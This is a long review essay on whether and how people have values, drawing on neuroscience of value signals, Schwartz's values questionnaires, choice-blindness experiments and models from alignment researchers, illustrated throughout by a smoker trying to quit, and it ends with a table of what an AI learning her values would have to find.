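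Procedures like these can produce signals that look like values. Hayden and Niv give the example of honeybees choosing a nest site. Sites differ in about 20 relevant ways, but a scout typically checks three or four, and not very accurately. Her signal to the swarm correlates weakly with the site's quality. Scouts then recruit others, and support for one site snowballs until the swarm moves there. Anyone recording the scouts would find a value signal, although no bee has worked out the site's overall value.

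They raise three problems with the brain recordings. First, most experiments offer only a few rewards, so neurons that merely identify the rewards could seem to rank them. With three juices, some of these neurons will by chance fire most for the best juice and least for the worst, and others will do the reverse. Orbitofrontal neurons show this mixture, and most show no relation to value. Second, the signals often depend on which other rewards are available. In a 1999 study by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the other option was better and strongly to the same reward when the other option was worse. Such a signal may reflect a comparison the brain has already made. Third, researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices, such as attention, will correlate with the inferred value.

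Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, based on how amounts of a currency add up. If neurons encode value, a new combination of two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should produce about the same activity as a single offer of 0.10 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of no such experiment when they wrote.

As an alternative, Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain learns directly what to do. In an actor-critic model, a "critic" predicts the reward to expect in a situation, and an "actor" strengthens actions that turn out better than predicted. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor's tendencies may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always gets the maximum but doesn't record that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. Such a model would explain some of the value-free learning described in the previous section. However, it removes only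 the values of individual actions. The critic still predicts rewards, and Hayden and Niv acknowledge that adding up different kinds of reward presupposes a common scale.

Defenders of the common currency have answers to several of these points. *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007) reported that the value code stays the same when the set of juices on offer changes. Offer value cells do adjust to the range of values on offer. If a cell can fire at most 20 spikes a second, it might add 5 spikes a second for each unit of value when offers run from 0 to 4, but only 2 when they run from 0 to 10. Without correction, this would make a juice seem less valuable just because larger amounts of it had become available. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reported that changing the range did not alter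 the monkeys' preferences, which suggests that later stages of the circuit correct for the adjustment.

The objection about identity is also weaker against the human studies. In the desert island experiment, the same chair had different values under different goals, so a code for chairs could not have produced the result. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes imaging work in which the orbitofrontal cortex distinguished between odours, while the neighbouring ventromedial area carried a value signal that did not depend on the odour. Neither finding rules out attention as an explanation, since people probably attend more to useful things. The stimulation results are better evidence here. Ballesta and colleagues argue that no causal evidence supports rival accounts, including those without an explicit comparison of values. But their current could have disrupted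 any process in the region that the choice depended on, not necessarily a comparison of values in Hayden and Niv's strict sense.

### A map of the task, or a circuit for values

Barack describes two main theories of what the orbitofrontal cortex represents. According to the value theory, it represents what the options are worth. According to the task state theory, it represents the structure of the situation, such as which rule currently applies and what leads to what.

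The effects of damage to the region are hard for the value theory to explain. Monkeys without a working orbitofrontal cortex can still learn which objects bring a reward and remember what they learned before the damage. They have more trouble when an outcome changes in value, such as when they have eaten their fill of a food. According to the task state theory, they can no longer update their picture of the situation, so they fall back on older preferences stored elsewhere. In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) similarly argue that animals don't need the region for simple choices between rewards whose value they have experienced directly. That could explain why Gardner's well-trained rats chose normally without it.

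The task state theory also has trouble explaining some findings. Monkeys with extensive orbitofrontal damage performed normally in a task that required them to keep track of a strategy no cue revealed. Some researchers now combine the theories and propose that the region sets or updates the values attached to task states. This fits the evidence better than either theory alone, including the evidence from human patients, who, according to Messimeris and colleagues, often go on choosing things associated with a food they no longer want. Studies of monkeys, rats and people support the region's role in adjusting behaviour to an outcome's current worth, which is the mark of goal-directed action, but there is much less support for its role in routine choices.

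Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, worked out how a circuit could compute and compare values. They trained 20 artificial neural networks by trial and error on five kinds of choice, including choices between risky offers, bundles of goods and offers shown one after another. The networks had separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, as the cortex does. All 20 learned the exchange rates the researchers had built into the rewards, and all developed offer value, chosen value and choice cells.

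The network chose between offers in two stages. The connections into the network stored the preferences and roughly multiplied each offer's size by its probability. Connections among the neurons then made the offers compete until one won. When Battista and colleagues removed the connections used for the competition, the network could no longer choose, but it still held information about the values. A preference for one juice was therefore a lasting feature of the wiring, and the neurons' activity reflected it only when an offer arrived.

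The training method used an actor and a critic, as in Hayden and Niv's alternative, but the networks still developed offer values. A system that learns what to do can evidently also represent what things are worth. But the researchers rewarded the networks on a single scale and gave them tasks in which multiplying and comparing values was the best solution, so the model shows only that a brain-like circuit could work this way. The model also comes partly from the laboratory that did the monkey recordings and stimulation, so it doesn't independently confirm those results.

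### From juice to honesty and friendship

The recordings and stimulation moderately support the mechanism reading for choices between familiar goods. The brain seems able to put such goods on a common scale, and activity in areas that carry this information can affect the choice. The brain might treat moral and social concerns similarly. Messimeris and colleagues discuss an "extended" common-currency hypothesis, under which the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also assigns values to social factors and principles. Imaging studies have found value signals there during social decisions, but it is unclear whether these signals influence behaviour. Phineas Gage lost both his judgement about money and his regard for other people after damage to this part of the brain, but this may be because one system served both or because the injury destroyed two separate systems.

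The juice method would be hard to apply to honesty. It depends on an exchange rate, which researchers find by offering a monkey more and more of one juice until it gives up the other. To find the smoker's exchange rate for honesty, they would have to offer her more and more money to lie to her daughter. If no sum is enough, there is no point of indifference and ρ has no finite value. She may not weigh the lie against the money at all, because she doesn't treat lying as an option. Her honesty would then resemble a learned policy more than a quantity of value, and a search for a value signal could miss it even though it governed what she did.

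Friendship may affect which goal a person adopts, before her brain rates the options for reaching it. In the studies by Frömer and colleagues and Castegnetti and colleagues, the signal mainly followed how well an option served the current goal. Someone helping a friend move house wants to get the furniture across town, and her brain might rate a van above a bicycle. That rating would be the same if she were moving the furniture for pay, so a recording of it would not reveal the friendship.

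## Questionnaires on the values people profess

Psychologists usually study concerns such as honesty and friendship by asking people about them. The most widely used theory of these professed values comes from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. AI researchers have also used his list of values to label activations in language models. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. But a questionnaire records only what people report, and these reports could be self-descriptions with little influence on what people do, rather than goals.

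### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz derives his list of values from the biological needs of individuals, the demands of cooperation, and what groups need to survive. He includes conformity, for example, because people can't live together smoothly unless they restrain impulses that would hurt others.

| Value | What it aims at | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
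| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Conservation |
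| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Partly self-enhancement, partly openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Openness to change |

The smoker's promise to her daughter falls under benevolence, which includes honesty and responsibility, and the pleasure of a cigarette falls under hedonism.

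The rows follow the order of the circle, and the last row connects back to the first. Schwartz explains this order by the consequences of actions. Working hard for a promotion serves achievement and may also bring authority, so achievement and power are neighbours. It also leaves less time for people who need help, so benevolence lies on the opposite side of the circle from achievement. A person can still hold opposing values. According to i2Insights' *Understanding values*, people pursue them through different acts, at different times and in different settings.

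Schwartz also holds that a value influences an action to the extent that it is relevant to the action and important to the person. This is close to modelling the person as an agent with goals, where the ten values are terms in a utility function and their importance sets the weights. The number ten is partly a convention, because the values form a continuum around the circle. *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, later divided the circle into 19 values.

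### How the portraits measure values

The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a series of people by what matters to them, without mentioning values. One portrait describes a woman who wants to help and care for the people around her, and another a woman who wants to be rich and own expensive things. Respondents say how much each person is like them, on a scale that researchers score from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The European Social Survey version has 21 portraits, three for universalism and two for each of the other values.

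Suppose the smoker gives the two benevolence portraits a 5 and a 6, so her benevolence score is 5.5. If her 21 answers average 4, her corrected score is 5.5 − 4 = 1.5. A neighbour gives the same two answers but finds nearly all the portraits similar to himself. His answers average 5, so his corrected score is 0.5. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, recommends this correction because he thinks behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, and therefore on their relative importance.

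### Evidence for the circle

Most of the evidence comes from an older questionnaire, in which people rate several dozen terms such as "social justice" as guiding principles in their lives. Schwartz reports results for 64,271 people in 210 samples from 67 countries. The researchers mapped the terms for each sample, placing two terms close together if people who rated one highly also tended to rate the other highly. The ten values formed distinct regions on these maps, in roughly the predicted order. But most samples were schoolteachers or university students, and the researchers had to judge where one region ended and the next began.

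The portraits gave similar maps in almost all of the 31 samples from 18 countries. The exceptions were Black South Africans in a national sample and 12-year-old girls in Uganda, whose answers did not clearly separate a few of the values. Answers to the older questionnaire had fitted the theory much worse in both countries, so its abstract wording probably caused some of the misfit. Schwartz acknowledges that nobody knows whether the theory applies to isolated tribal groups with little exposure to cities, mass media and markets.

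A group of Israeli students completed both questionnaires. Their power scores on the portraits correlated 0.60 with power on the older questionnaire, 0.39 with achievement and −0.43 with universalism. Correcting for each person's average produces some negative correlation by itself. If ten equally variable scores must average zero, the average correlation between two of them is −1/9, or about −0.11, even if no values conflict. But this does not explain why power correlates positively with achievement, or why its most negative correlation is with universalism.

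These correlations compare people with one another, so they show that people who care a lot about power tend to care less about universalism, but not that anyone feels torn between the two. To study change within individuals, *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* followed 465 high-school students for three years and found that changes in their values were related in a pattern that mirrored the circle.

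### Stability over weeks and decades

If people answer from lasting priorities, their answers should stay similar over time. Students completed the portraits twice, two weeks apart in Israel and six weeks apart in Germany, and their two sets of scores correlated between 0.62 and 0.88, depending on the value. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed 3,962 New Zealand adults for three years. The correlations over that period ranged from 0.58 to 0.60 for the four broader groups of values, according to Sociotype's *How Your Values Change Over a Lifetime*, a secondary source. Since scores shift even over a few weeks, some of the apparent change over three years is probably measurement error.

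*Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found that American adults kept their positions relative to one another on values nearly as well as on personality traits over three years. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that other people's reports of a person's values were just as stable over three years as the person's own. The stability therefore doesn't come only from people repeating a fixed story about themselves, although their acquaintances may have fixed ideas about them too.

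People can keep their relative positions while everyone's values shift in the same direction. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found such shifts in two German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years. Up to the age of 40, self-transcendence and conservation became more important and self-enhancement less so. The longer panel had not used Schwartz's questionnaire, and the researchers measured conservation there partly by how much people wanted children and a happy partnership. Some of the rise in conservation may therefore reflect people starting families. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 people in a Dutch panel over 12 years and found that change occurred mainly among Millennials, the youngest generation in the study.

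Schwartz thinks that people adapt their values to their circumstances. They usually come to care more about what they can attain and less about what they can't, although the reverse holds for security and material well-being. This is a problem for modelling a person as an agent with a fixed utility function, because such an agent would value an outcome just as much after losing the chance to reach it. An AI assistant could also change what a person values by making some things easier to attain.

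### From values to behaviour

People might profess values they do not hold. Schwartz cites evidence from Finland and Israel that people who try to make a good impression do not rate values as more important than other people do. A stronger test is whether the ratings predict behaviour.

In one experiment, 90 Israeli students decided how to divide money with an unnamed member of their group. The cooperative option gave the student the equivalent of €1, which was €0.20 less than the most profitable option, and gave the other person €0.80. Of the students who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated, compared with between 35% and 43% in the other three combinations of high and low ratings. Valuing benevolence was evidently not enough to make most students cooperate if they also valued power, as one would expect if people weigh competing goals.

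Schwartz reports similar patterns outside the laboratory, but most of the correlations are small.

| Behaviour | People | Highest correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in the game, Israel | 90 | Benevolence, 0.38 | Power, −0.37 |
| Voting centre-right rather than centre-left, Italy | 2,849 | Security, 0.20 | Universalism, −0.28 |
| Political activism, France | 1,244 | Universalism, 0.28 | Security, −0.31 |
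| Drinking alcohol, South Africa | 3,210 | Hedonism, 0.12 | Tradition, −0.18 |

A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the differences between people. In the Italian study, this was still far more than income, education, age or gender explained, since none of them had a correlation with voting above 0.08. However, the voters and activists reported their own behaviour, so a wish to appear consistent could have raised those correlations.

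Some values predict behaviour better than others. Bardi and Schwartz, in *Values and Behavior*, found that stimulation and tradition were strongly related to behaviour, but security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. They suggest that social norms may explain the weaker relations. If everyone is expected to help a neighbour, people who care little about benevolence will help too. The game may have shown a clearer effect of benevolence because the students did not know who would receive the money.

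Intentions predict behaviour better than values do. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* reports an analysis of 422 studies in which intentions had an average correlation of 0.53 with later behaviour. If half of all people intended to do something and half did it, this correlation would mean that about 76% of those who intended to do it followed through, and about 24% of the others did it anyway.

Part of this correlation could arise because people intend to do what they already do. Experiments that change people's intentions avoid this problem. McDermott (2016) describes Webb and Sheeran's meta-analysis of 47 such experiments. On average, the interventions strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. Intentions therefore seem to affect behaviour, but a change in intention tends to produce a smaller change in behaviour.

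Jackson (2023), in *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity*, reports a meta-analysis in which 47.6% of people who intended to exercise did not. Very few people exercised without intending to, so an intention seems almost necessary for exercise but far from sufficient.

The gap between what people say and what they do does not show that they lack goals. A smoker may say she intends to quit and then smoke because she discounts the future steeply, because being on her balcony triggers the habit, or because she only said what her doctor wanted to hear. Her stated intention is a poor guide to what she wants only in the last case.

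### Defending answers they never gave

If people answer questionnaires by consulting a stored value, they should notice when someone swaps their answer for its opposite. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this on 160 people in a Swedish park. Participants rated their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

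A slip of paper, lightly glued to the first page, carried some of the statements. When participants turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now saw her mark next to a statement that it should be permitted. The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

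Participants missed just over half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. This failure to notice a switched answer is called choice blindness. The missed reversals moved people's positions by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged transcripts of the explanations. By their unanimous judgement, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

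Some participants may have noticed but been too polite to object. Hall and colleagues tried to make objecting easy by setting no time limit and asking increasingly direct questions afterwards. They counted anyone who claimed to have sensed something wrong as having noticed. Participants may also have trusted their own handwriting over their memory, which would explain why they accepted the answer. But it would also mean that they had no stored attitude strong enough to make them doubt a mark on paper.

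Stored attitudes seem to have played some part. People noticed reversals more often when their ratings were more extreme, though they missed 31.4% of reversals even when their answers were at the ends of the scale. Among participants who described themselves as politically active, those who rated current issues noticed more reversals at the time than those who rated general principles. But people who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than others.

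The experiment is weaker evidence about Schwartz's values, because its statements often set one value against another. Surveillance offers security but reduces independence, so a person who cares about both could sincerely defend either position. Her priorities could be stable even if she forms her view of surveillance only when asked. A more direct test would reverse people's answers to Schwartz's portraits.

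### Goals and self-descriptions

The findings on stability and choice blindness are compatible if people have lasting but rough priorities and construct many of their specific answers from them. Their scores would hardly correlate at around 0.6 after three years if they invented every answer, and they would rarely defend the opposite of an answer if they looked each one up in a precise internal ranking.

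The questionnaire asks people which portraits resemble them, so these priorities are partly self-descriptions, but they do not seem to describe only how people usually behave. Someone can value creativity without being creative. *Personality traits and personal values*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, found that values and personality traits are related but distinct.

A self-description can also work as a goal. Schwartz describes experiments by Verplanken and Holland in which reminding people of a value could make them act on it, if it was already important to them. Drawing people's attention to themselves also strengthened the link between their values and their behaviour. The smoker may therefore be more likely to keep her promise when something reminds her that she is a person who keeps promises. Her professed value would then guide her behaviour, but not like a utility function that weighs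 every outcome in every choice. It doesn't have to be a stored quantity of the kind neuroscientists look for either, because a memory of the sort of person she wants to be could have the same effect.

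## Competing models of how values work in the mind

According to the experiments and questionnaires, someone like the smoker has priorities that are probably lasting but rough. Some of her actions are habits, and her brain seems to rate options mainly by how well they serve her current goal. A single utility function does not easily explain all of this, so several researchers have proposed other models of what a person's values are. They present most of these as rough sketches. The researchers who ran the experiments were also asking other questions, so fitting the results well only weakly supports a model.

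### Many parts instead of one agent

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, suggests that a mind contains several subagents, and that utility functions may describe the subagents better than they describe the whole person. He starts from predictive processing, a theory in which the brain predicts its sensory input and acts to make some of those predictions come true. One subagent might track hunger and another social status. Each predicts a desirable level of what it tracks and prompts action when the actual level differs. The person's behaviour results from the subagents' cooperation or conflict.

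A group of subagents can behave in ways that no utility function fits, even if each subagent is consistent. Suppose three subagents decide by majority vote how a smoker deals with a craving.

| What the subagent tracks | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Gum | Patch | Cigarette |
| How she looks to others | Patch | Cigarette | Gum |
| Relief from craving | Cigarette | Gum | Patch |

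Two of the three subagents rank gum above a patch, two rank a patch above a cigarette, and two rank a cigarette above gum. This produces the cycle that ruled out a utility function in the first section. However, a fixed vote would settle each pair the same way every time, so it does not explain why most of the Californian students who divided money among three securities contradicted themselves directly. The subagents' influence would have to shift between decisions, or the students must also have made errors.

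Kulveit expects people to come closer to maximising expected utility in narrow domains, where one subagent is mostly in charge, and to be less consistent when very different concerns compete. For example, someone may trade shares for money at steady rates but trade money, free time and friendship at rates that vary widely between situations. The high consistency scores on repeated questions about money fit this prediction. Preference reversals fit less well, because people who choose one bet and put a higher price on the other are dealing only with money. A single agent who finds some comparisons harder than others would also be less consistent across domains, so the prediction does not clearly favour the subagent model.

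Some parts of the mind may not be agents. In Collins's account of learning, the habit module strengthens whatever a person does, without pursuing any goal. Shard theory, another proposal from alignment research, allows for such parts. According to this theory, when an action brings a reward, the brain strengthens the processes that led to the action, so that they have more influence in similar circumstances. This produces many influences on decisions, called shards, which particular contexts trigger. A shard can be as simple as a reflex or can involve planning. The balcony might trigger an influence towards smoking, and a photograph of her daughter an influence against it. On this theory, the smoker's values consist of such influences.

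Shard theory predicts that changing the cues around a person will change which of her values guide her, even if her beliefs and the available outcomes stay the same. The experiments on reminding people of an important value support this, because the reminder could make them act on it. The maze experiment also supports it, since heavily trained participants first followed their old rules and then corrected themselves, as if a fast influence had given way to a slower one. But Collins found that repetition can strengthen an action even without reward, so reward can't be the only thing that forms these influences.

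The theory is also hard to refute. Anyone can explain an odd action afterwards by adding a shard for it, much as the greedy pair fits any behaviour by assigning reward to whatever the person did. A real test would use someone's learning history to predict which cues will affect them. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, adds that explaining the parts well would not make broader patterns disappear, just as molecular physics does not abolish temperature. People's scores on the values questionnaires are fairly stable over three years, so there is probably some broader pattern to explain.

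### Concepts that reward makes attractive

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) suggests that human values are concepts the brain forms by grouping situations that lead to similar rewards, and that these concepts have taken on a good or bad feeling of their own. Reinforcement learning theory distinguishes reward, which is feedback at a particular moment, from the value of a situation, which is the reward a learner can expect to reach from it. A brain has to group situations by the rewards they lead to in order to learn efficiently. For example, a smoker who has felt relief from smoking on balconies, outside offices and after meals comes to like the idea of a cigarette break, even when she has no craving.

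These feelings spread to associated things and situations. Someone attacked on a street may come to fear the street. A person who avoids zoos for fear of snakes may start to dread any situation where someone might invite her to one. An artificial learner does something similar when it passes the value of one state back to the states that lead to it. The feelings also depend on the body's needs. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but when they lack salt they start to want it, even before they have tasted it in that condition.

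Sotala separates wanting something from liking it, because they depend on different processes in the brain. He thinks an AI should give more weight to what people like, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. This weighting would matter for a smoker who still craves cigarettes but no longer enjoys them. Choices alone can hide such differences. In one task, children point at either a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing they will receive the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats anyway, so an observer who went only by the outcome would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

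Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, proposes a related model that gives language and culture a larger role. In his model, people learn concepts such as honesty from how others talk, and reward then makes some of these concepts attractive. This attraction spreads between concepts that people often encounter together. A listener who keeps hearing a slogan alongside things she likes may come to like the slogan, even if nobody has given her a reason to. If Millidge is right, repeated association alone should be able to change what people value.

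Schwartz's circle of values is compatible with this model, since people who rate power highly also tend to rate achievement highly, and the two concepts are closely related. But Schwartz explains the pattern by saying that a single action can serve both values, and correlations between ratings can't show which explanation is right. The model accounts for choice blindness better, because it allows people to feel good about values that conflict on a particular issue.

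The goal-image experiments are harder to explain with Sotala's version, in which value comes from past rewards, because the images became rewarding as soon as participants adopted them as goals. Millidge's model allows for this, because the cortex can send its concepts back to the reward system and create new rewards. Neither version makes precise predictions, and Sotala says his is not yet specific enough to make new ones. He also admits that it does not fully explain why people act against their desires about their own desires. It can describe the smoker as liking cigarettes and disliking the thought of being a smoker, but it does not explain why the smoker still smokes.

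### Reward as evidence about oneself

People often talk as if they could be wrong about what they want. Someone may say she thought she wanted a job, but tried it and found it dull. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and David Lorell take such remarks nearly literally. They propose that people have beliefs about their own values, and that the brain's reward signals are evidence about those values. On this view, the person who found the job dull has corrected a belief about what she values.

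The essay describes someone eating escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae, for the first time. They taste good, so he raises his estimate of how much he values them. He lowers it when he learns what they are and feels disgusted. Then he hears that they are healthy, and because he already values health, he raises the estimate again without any new reward. Later he reasons that he would feel disgust at eating any insect, whatever he valued, so the disgust is weak evidence about his values. He therefore partly reverses the reduction he made because of it.

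Statisticians call this last step explaining away, and the smoker can illustrate it with some invented numbers. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she does and does not value smoking for itself. She feels great relief when she lights up, and believes this has a probability of 0.9 if she values smoking and 0.1 if she doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she values smoking rises to

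0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

She then learns that nicotine ends the withdrawal symptoms it causes, so a dependent smoker would feel relief with a probability of 0.8 even if she did not value smoking. The result falls to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The relief is as strong as before, but she can infer almost nothing about her values from it. The model therefore predicts that learning where a feeling comes from can change what people think they want, even when the feeling stays the same.

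These beliefs can be right or wrong only if they are about something. The follow-up essay *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* compares values to a fictional character. Harry Potter does not exist, but readers can learn about him because many books and films describe the same boy. Similarly, a person has values to the extent that one consistent set of values summarises her many reward signals. The essay acknowledges that there may be no such summary, in which case sceptics would be right that there is nothing for people to learn.

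The same idea distinguishes a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. Ageing and pregnancy can change a person's values because they can alter her rewards for a long time. Someone who seeks power and then finds that she hates stepping on others has probably learned about values she already had. Wentworth expects most apparent changes in values to be corrected beliefs like hers, though he notes that this is hard to check because few people track the difference.

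Some evidence fits this expectation poorly. Schwartz found that people usually come to care less about things they cannot attain. Losing the chance of a promotion is not evidence that one would have disliked it, so this looks more like a change in values than a better estimate. Choice blindness gives the model mixed support. Participants accepted a mark on paper as evidence of their own opinions, as one would expect if people infer what they think. But many also gave sincere explanations for views they had never expressed, so a remark like "I thought I wanted it" could be a story made up afterwards.

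Another objection, from a reader of the Harry Potter essay, is that a person who lost all her reward signals and received a device for programming new ones would probably use what she already cared about to decide what should feel rewarding. The new rewards therefore could not be evidence of her values. A reply compares this to restoring a wiped database from a temporary copy, which is unusual and does not change where the data normally comes from. The goal-image experiments suggest that such cases may be less unusual than the reply implies. If adopting a goal can make an image rewarding, the reward is poor evidence that the goal was worth adopting.

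### Whether values drive action

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, objected that what Wentworth calls values is closer to what most people call desires. A person with an itchy nose desires to scratch it but probably wouldn't call scratching one of her values. Wentworth replied that scratching is a minor value, and that desires tend to be more short-sighted than values. Byrnes answered that desires can be long-term too, such as the desire to become a parent one day.

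Byrnes instead proposes that a person desires something if the thought of it motivates her, and values it if the thought of herself pursuing it also motivates her. A smoker may find a cigarette appealing but not the thought of herself as a smoker. A comment under *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* points out that other drug users say they value their drug, and attributes the difference to whether they like the idea of themselves taking it.

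Byrnes then argued that any model of values needs some quantity that determines what a person does, so it is almost true by definition that she does whatever scores highest on it. Wentworth had first said that this quantity was the person's values, and later that he had meant her estimate of them. But if her estimate determined her actions, she would always do what she currently believed to be most in line with her values, whereas the smoker can light a cigarette while knowing that it goes against hers. Wentworth accepted this and tentatively concluded that neither values nor estimates of them directly control decisions from moment to moment.

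The concession does not change Wentworth's account of what values are, but he now needs a separate explanation of action. He also has no worked-out answer to Byrnes's question of how the brain would mark one part of its model of the world as its values, though he guesses that this part has some built-in structure. Byrnes thinks the quantity that drives action lies outside that model, in the striatum. He thinks people's picture of their own values is distinct from this quantity, just as a mental picture of an arm is distinct from the arm.

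The gap between intentions and behaviour and the experiments on habits both support separating action from professed values. They give less support to Byrnes's claim that people always do what motivates them most. If "motivates" just means "leads to action", the claim, like the greedy pair, fits any behaviour. It becomes testable when he ties motivation to a particular brain structure. Researchers have found value signals in the ventral striatum, but also in many other places, so the recordings do not settle whether he is right.

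Another participant in the discussion thought the smoker's problem was a conflict between values. He suggested that when people say they do not always act on their values, they mean that they do not always approve of how such conflicts turn out. The disagreement matters in practice because an assistant that counted her craving as a value would have to give it some weight. Byrnes suggests distinguishing cravings from values by whether a person would mind losing them. He would not mind an AI stopping his nose from itching, but he would mind it removing a wish to have children. The smoker would probably welcome a pill that ended her cravings and refuse one that ended her concern for her daughter.

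### Reward as a target for AI

An AI could also try to serve the rewards from which people learn their values. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin asks whether this would be good for people. His test is whether a life that scored highly by some measure of a person's values would be a good life for her. He defines a human reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Food and some kinds of social contact are innately rewarding, but people have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends.

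A life with a lot of such reward might be good in many ways. It would include plenty of food and little injury or illness, and if social rewards depend on real relationships, it would include those too. It could lack knowledge and achievement, but some psychologists and computer scientists argue that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If they are right, such a life would also involve learning and developing one's abilities.

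Butlin is nevertheless doubtful, because an animal's brain generates its own reward signals, whereas in standard reinforcement learning reward reaches the agent from outside. An AI that maximised the brain's signals might therefore do best by stimulating it directly. If pleasure is the same as reward, a pleasant simulated life would also score highly, and many philosophers deny that such a life would be good. Wentworth and Lorell's model can avoid part of this problem, because a person need not treat a reward as evidence of her values when she knows that stimulation caused it.

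People may also lack a single reward function, because the brain seems to have several systems for learning values, and these may use different reward functions. Reinforcement learning may even be the wrong model of human choice, a doubt that Collins's results and the goal-image experiments strengthen. An innate reward function might still shape the goals people adopt, but the experiments did not test for one.

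### Reasons, roles and the options people consider

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people form preferences from reasons, from the norms they accept and from the roles they occupy, so preferences are not basic. The smoker has a reason as a mother to keep her promise, and a reason as a patient to tell her doctor the truth about her smoking. These reasons need not be comparable on one scale, and when they do not settle a choice, she may have no preference either way.

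If preferences rest on reasons, they should change when a reason disappears, even if the options stay the same. A smoker who is quitting only to save money should lose interest in quitting if cigarettes become free, whereas one who is quitting because of a promise should not. The model also predicts gaps in people's preferences, like those that Nielsen and Rigotti found. It fits Bardi and Schwartz's suggestion that social norms weaken the link between benevolence and behaviour.

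The reasons people give for a judgement are not always what led them to it. Psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose work Sotala discusses, told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and using contraception, and are happy about it afterwards. Most people condemn the act immediately, and some mention the risk of birth defects even though the story rules it out. Haidt concludes that moral reasoning usually comes after the judgement, though he thinks people do reason when their intuitions conflict. An AI that collected people's stated reasons might therefore learn how they defend their judgements instead of how they reach them. Haidt's conclusion does not refute the view that people should be able to justify their preferences with reasons.

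The models above mostly concern how people rate options. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that a person's values also lie partly in which options she considers. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch, she still asks "meat or dairy?" Someone with the same tastes who asked "spicy or not?" might choose a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still holds some of her old values.

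A critic could reply that Masha's question is only a leftover from values she has given up. For some artificial agents, Aronowitz agrees that how they divide up the possibilities merely reflects their values. A designer can give an agent a reward function and then choose the most useful way of dividing up its options, scored by

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here c is a way of dividing up the situation, U(π_c) is the expected utility of the best plan the agent can make with it, and C(c) is the mental effort of using it. An agent escaping a hedge maze needs only a floor plan, while one trimming the hedges also needs their heights. The designer can work out the best division from the reward function, the setting and the mental effort involved alone.

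Human divisions also have other sources. In one study that Aronowitz cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French tends to use a new verb when a moving object changes direction, and French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark such a change as a new event. Divisions like these are stored in long-term memory, and revising them every time a person's values changed would take a lot of effort. Aronowitz therefore thinks they contain information about what people care about that is missing from their current rewards.

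This evidence supports her claim that people's divisions have a history, but it doesn't show that past values shape them, since a French speaker doesn't value changes of direction. Aronowitz also says she knows of no attempt to test whether past values survive in the way people divide up their options. Her proposal still draws attention to this process, which choice experiments miss because the experimenters choose the options. For example, after the smoker quits, she may still plan a train journey around the stops long enough for a cigarette. On Aronowitz's view, she would be ambivalent about smoking even if she never smoked again.

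### What an AI would have to find

Each model gives an AI something different to look for.

| Model | What the AI would have to find | In the smoker's case |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents | What each subagent pursues, and how they share control | The parts of her that seek relief, health and approval, and when each one prevails |
| Concepts made attractive by reward | Her sources of reward, her concepts and the feelings attached to them | Why "cigarette break" feels good and "smoker" feels bad |
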